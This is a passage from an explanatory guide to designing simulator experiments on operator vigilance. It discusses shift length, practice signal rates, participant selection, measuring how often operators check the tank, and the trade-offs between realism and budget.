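A 12-hour simulated shift for each of 24 operators would take 288 hours of simulator time. Four-hour sessions would reduce this to 96 hours but would omit the end of the night. One compromise is to bring operators to the simulator after they have worked eight hours of a real shift. They would arrive tired, but the walk and change of scene might wake them up. Somebody would also have to run the plant while they were away.

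Long tests are feasible with volunteers. In 1989 Joel Warm and colleagues had people work in a simulated workplace for 12 hours a day on three consecutive days. Each day included four one-hour vigilance tasks, with data entry in between. People became more drowsy and strained over the day and the week, especially when the vigilance task taxed memory and the data entry was heavy. A single four-hour session would not show this build-up.

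Practice can distort the test because it teaches people how often to expect a failure. In the 1977 air traffic experiment, participants received three signals in three minutes of practice, then one every three minutes in the session. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people who practise with frequent signals later detect more, whatever the later signal rate. Gawron reports that newly trained operators show a smaller decrement if signals were rare in training. Both findings could be true if frequent practice signals raise performance at the start and expectations then fall during the watch.

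To prepare operators for the plant test, the researcher could spend one day showing them what a stuck valve looks like, then have them run the simulator on other days with nothing going wrong. Experienced operators need less of this preparation because they already know from working in the plant how rarely valves stick.

The participants should be operators from this plant or one like it. Students are easier to recruit, but they don't know what the tank level should be, so a miss might show only that they didn't recognise the fault. Operators who volunteer may be more interested in the subject, and more watchful, than their colleagues. The researcher can reduce this problem by selecting whole shifts, if the operators agree and the manager promises not to use individual results against them.

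### What to measure

The main result should be the share of operators who notice the first failure within eight minutes. As the earlier calculations on rare failures showed, 24 yes-or-no results give only a rough estimate of this share. The researcher should also report how many operators took longer than two, four, six and eight minutes.

Operators' checks provide much more data than their responses to failures, because researchers can measure checking when nothing has failed. The plant's computers may already record which screen is open, and an eye tracker can show whether the operator looked at the tank level. Researchers can then compare checking in the simulator with checking in the plant.

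Suppose that a fault must be noticed within 8 minutes, and that operators check the tank every 4 minutes in the simulator but every 15 minutes at work. If they check at regular intervals and recognise the fault whenever they look, they will catch every failure in time in the simulator but only about 53 percent (8 ÷ 15) in the plant. A perfect simulator score would then be very weak evidence of performance in the plant, and the researcher would know this from the checking intervals, without waiting nine years for a valve to stick.

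The session should continue after the operator notices the fault, because in a real plant one failure can set off scores of lights and alarms. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which people who moved suddenly from slow to rapid events detected fewer signals than people who had faced rapid events throughout. A second fault during the alarms would show whether the operator can still monitor the rest of the plant after a quiet night.

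### Where the choices conflict

The researcher cannot have a rare failure, a long shift, experienced operators and a precise result all at once without an enormous budget. Each compromise has a price:

| Compromise | What the researcher gains | What the researcher loses |
|---|---|---|
| Four failures per operator instead of one | 96 results from 24 people | 72 of the results are no longer first failures, and operators come to expect more |
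| A four-hour session instead of a full shift | Two-thirds less simulator time | Any decline late in the shift |
| Students instead of operators | Larger groups and a more precise rate | Knowledge of the plant, and habits formed over years |
| A simpler panel with fewer duties | Shorter training and easier analysis | Most of the reasons that operators look away |
| A warning that a valve may stick | Operators know what the test expects of them | A realistic rate of checking |
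| Eye tracking throughout | Hundreds of looks to analyse | Some realism, because operators know that someone is recording them |

Researchers can ease the conflict over how many failures to include by ordering the sessions carefully. If every operator's first session contains one unexpected failure, the results fairly estimate how operators respond to a first failure. The same operators can then return for sessions with several failures, which are better suited to comparing two displays or two alarm sounds. Researchers should report the two sets of results separately, because the later sessions will probably make monitoring look better than it is.

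If the manager can afford only one part of this, measuring how often operators check the tank on real shifts is probably the best value. It would show whether they look often enough to have a chance of recognising the fault, but not whether they would recognise it.

### Questions to ask about a published result

Someone who cannot run a test has to judge how far an existing experiment applies. These questions bring out the differences that matter most:

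- Does the decision depend on the size of the effect, its direction or its mechanism? A manager who is setting a maximum length of watch needs the size. One who is choosing between two kinds of reminder may need only the mechanism.
- How long did the signal last, and how long does the operator have at work?
- Could participants recognise the signal at a glance, or did they have to compare readings or know what was normal?
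- How often did signals occur, in practice as well as in the test?
- What else did participants have to do, and did it take their eyes or their thoughts away from the display?
- How long was the longest watch, and at what time of day? Nobody should assume that a two-hour afternoon session represents the end of a night shift.
- Did participants know the system, and could they choose when to look?
- Did the researchers report false alarms and the longest delays, or only an average or a detection rate?
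- Has anyone measured how often people check the same kind of display at work? If they check less often there than in the experiment, the published detection rate is probably too high.
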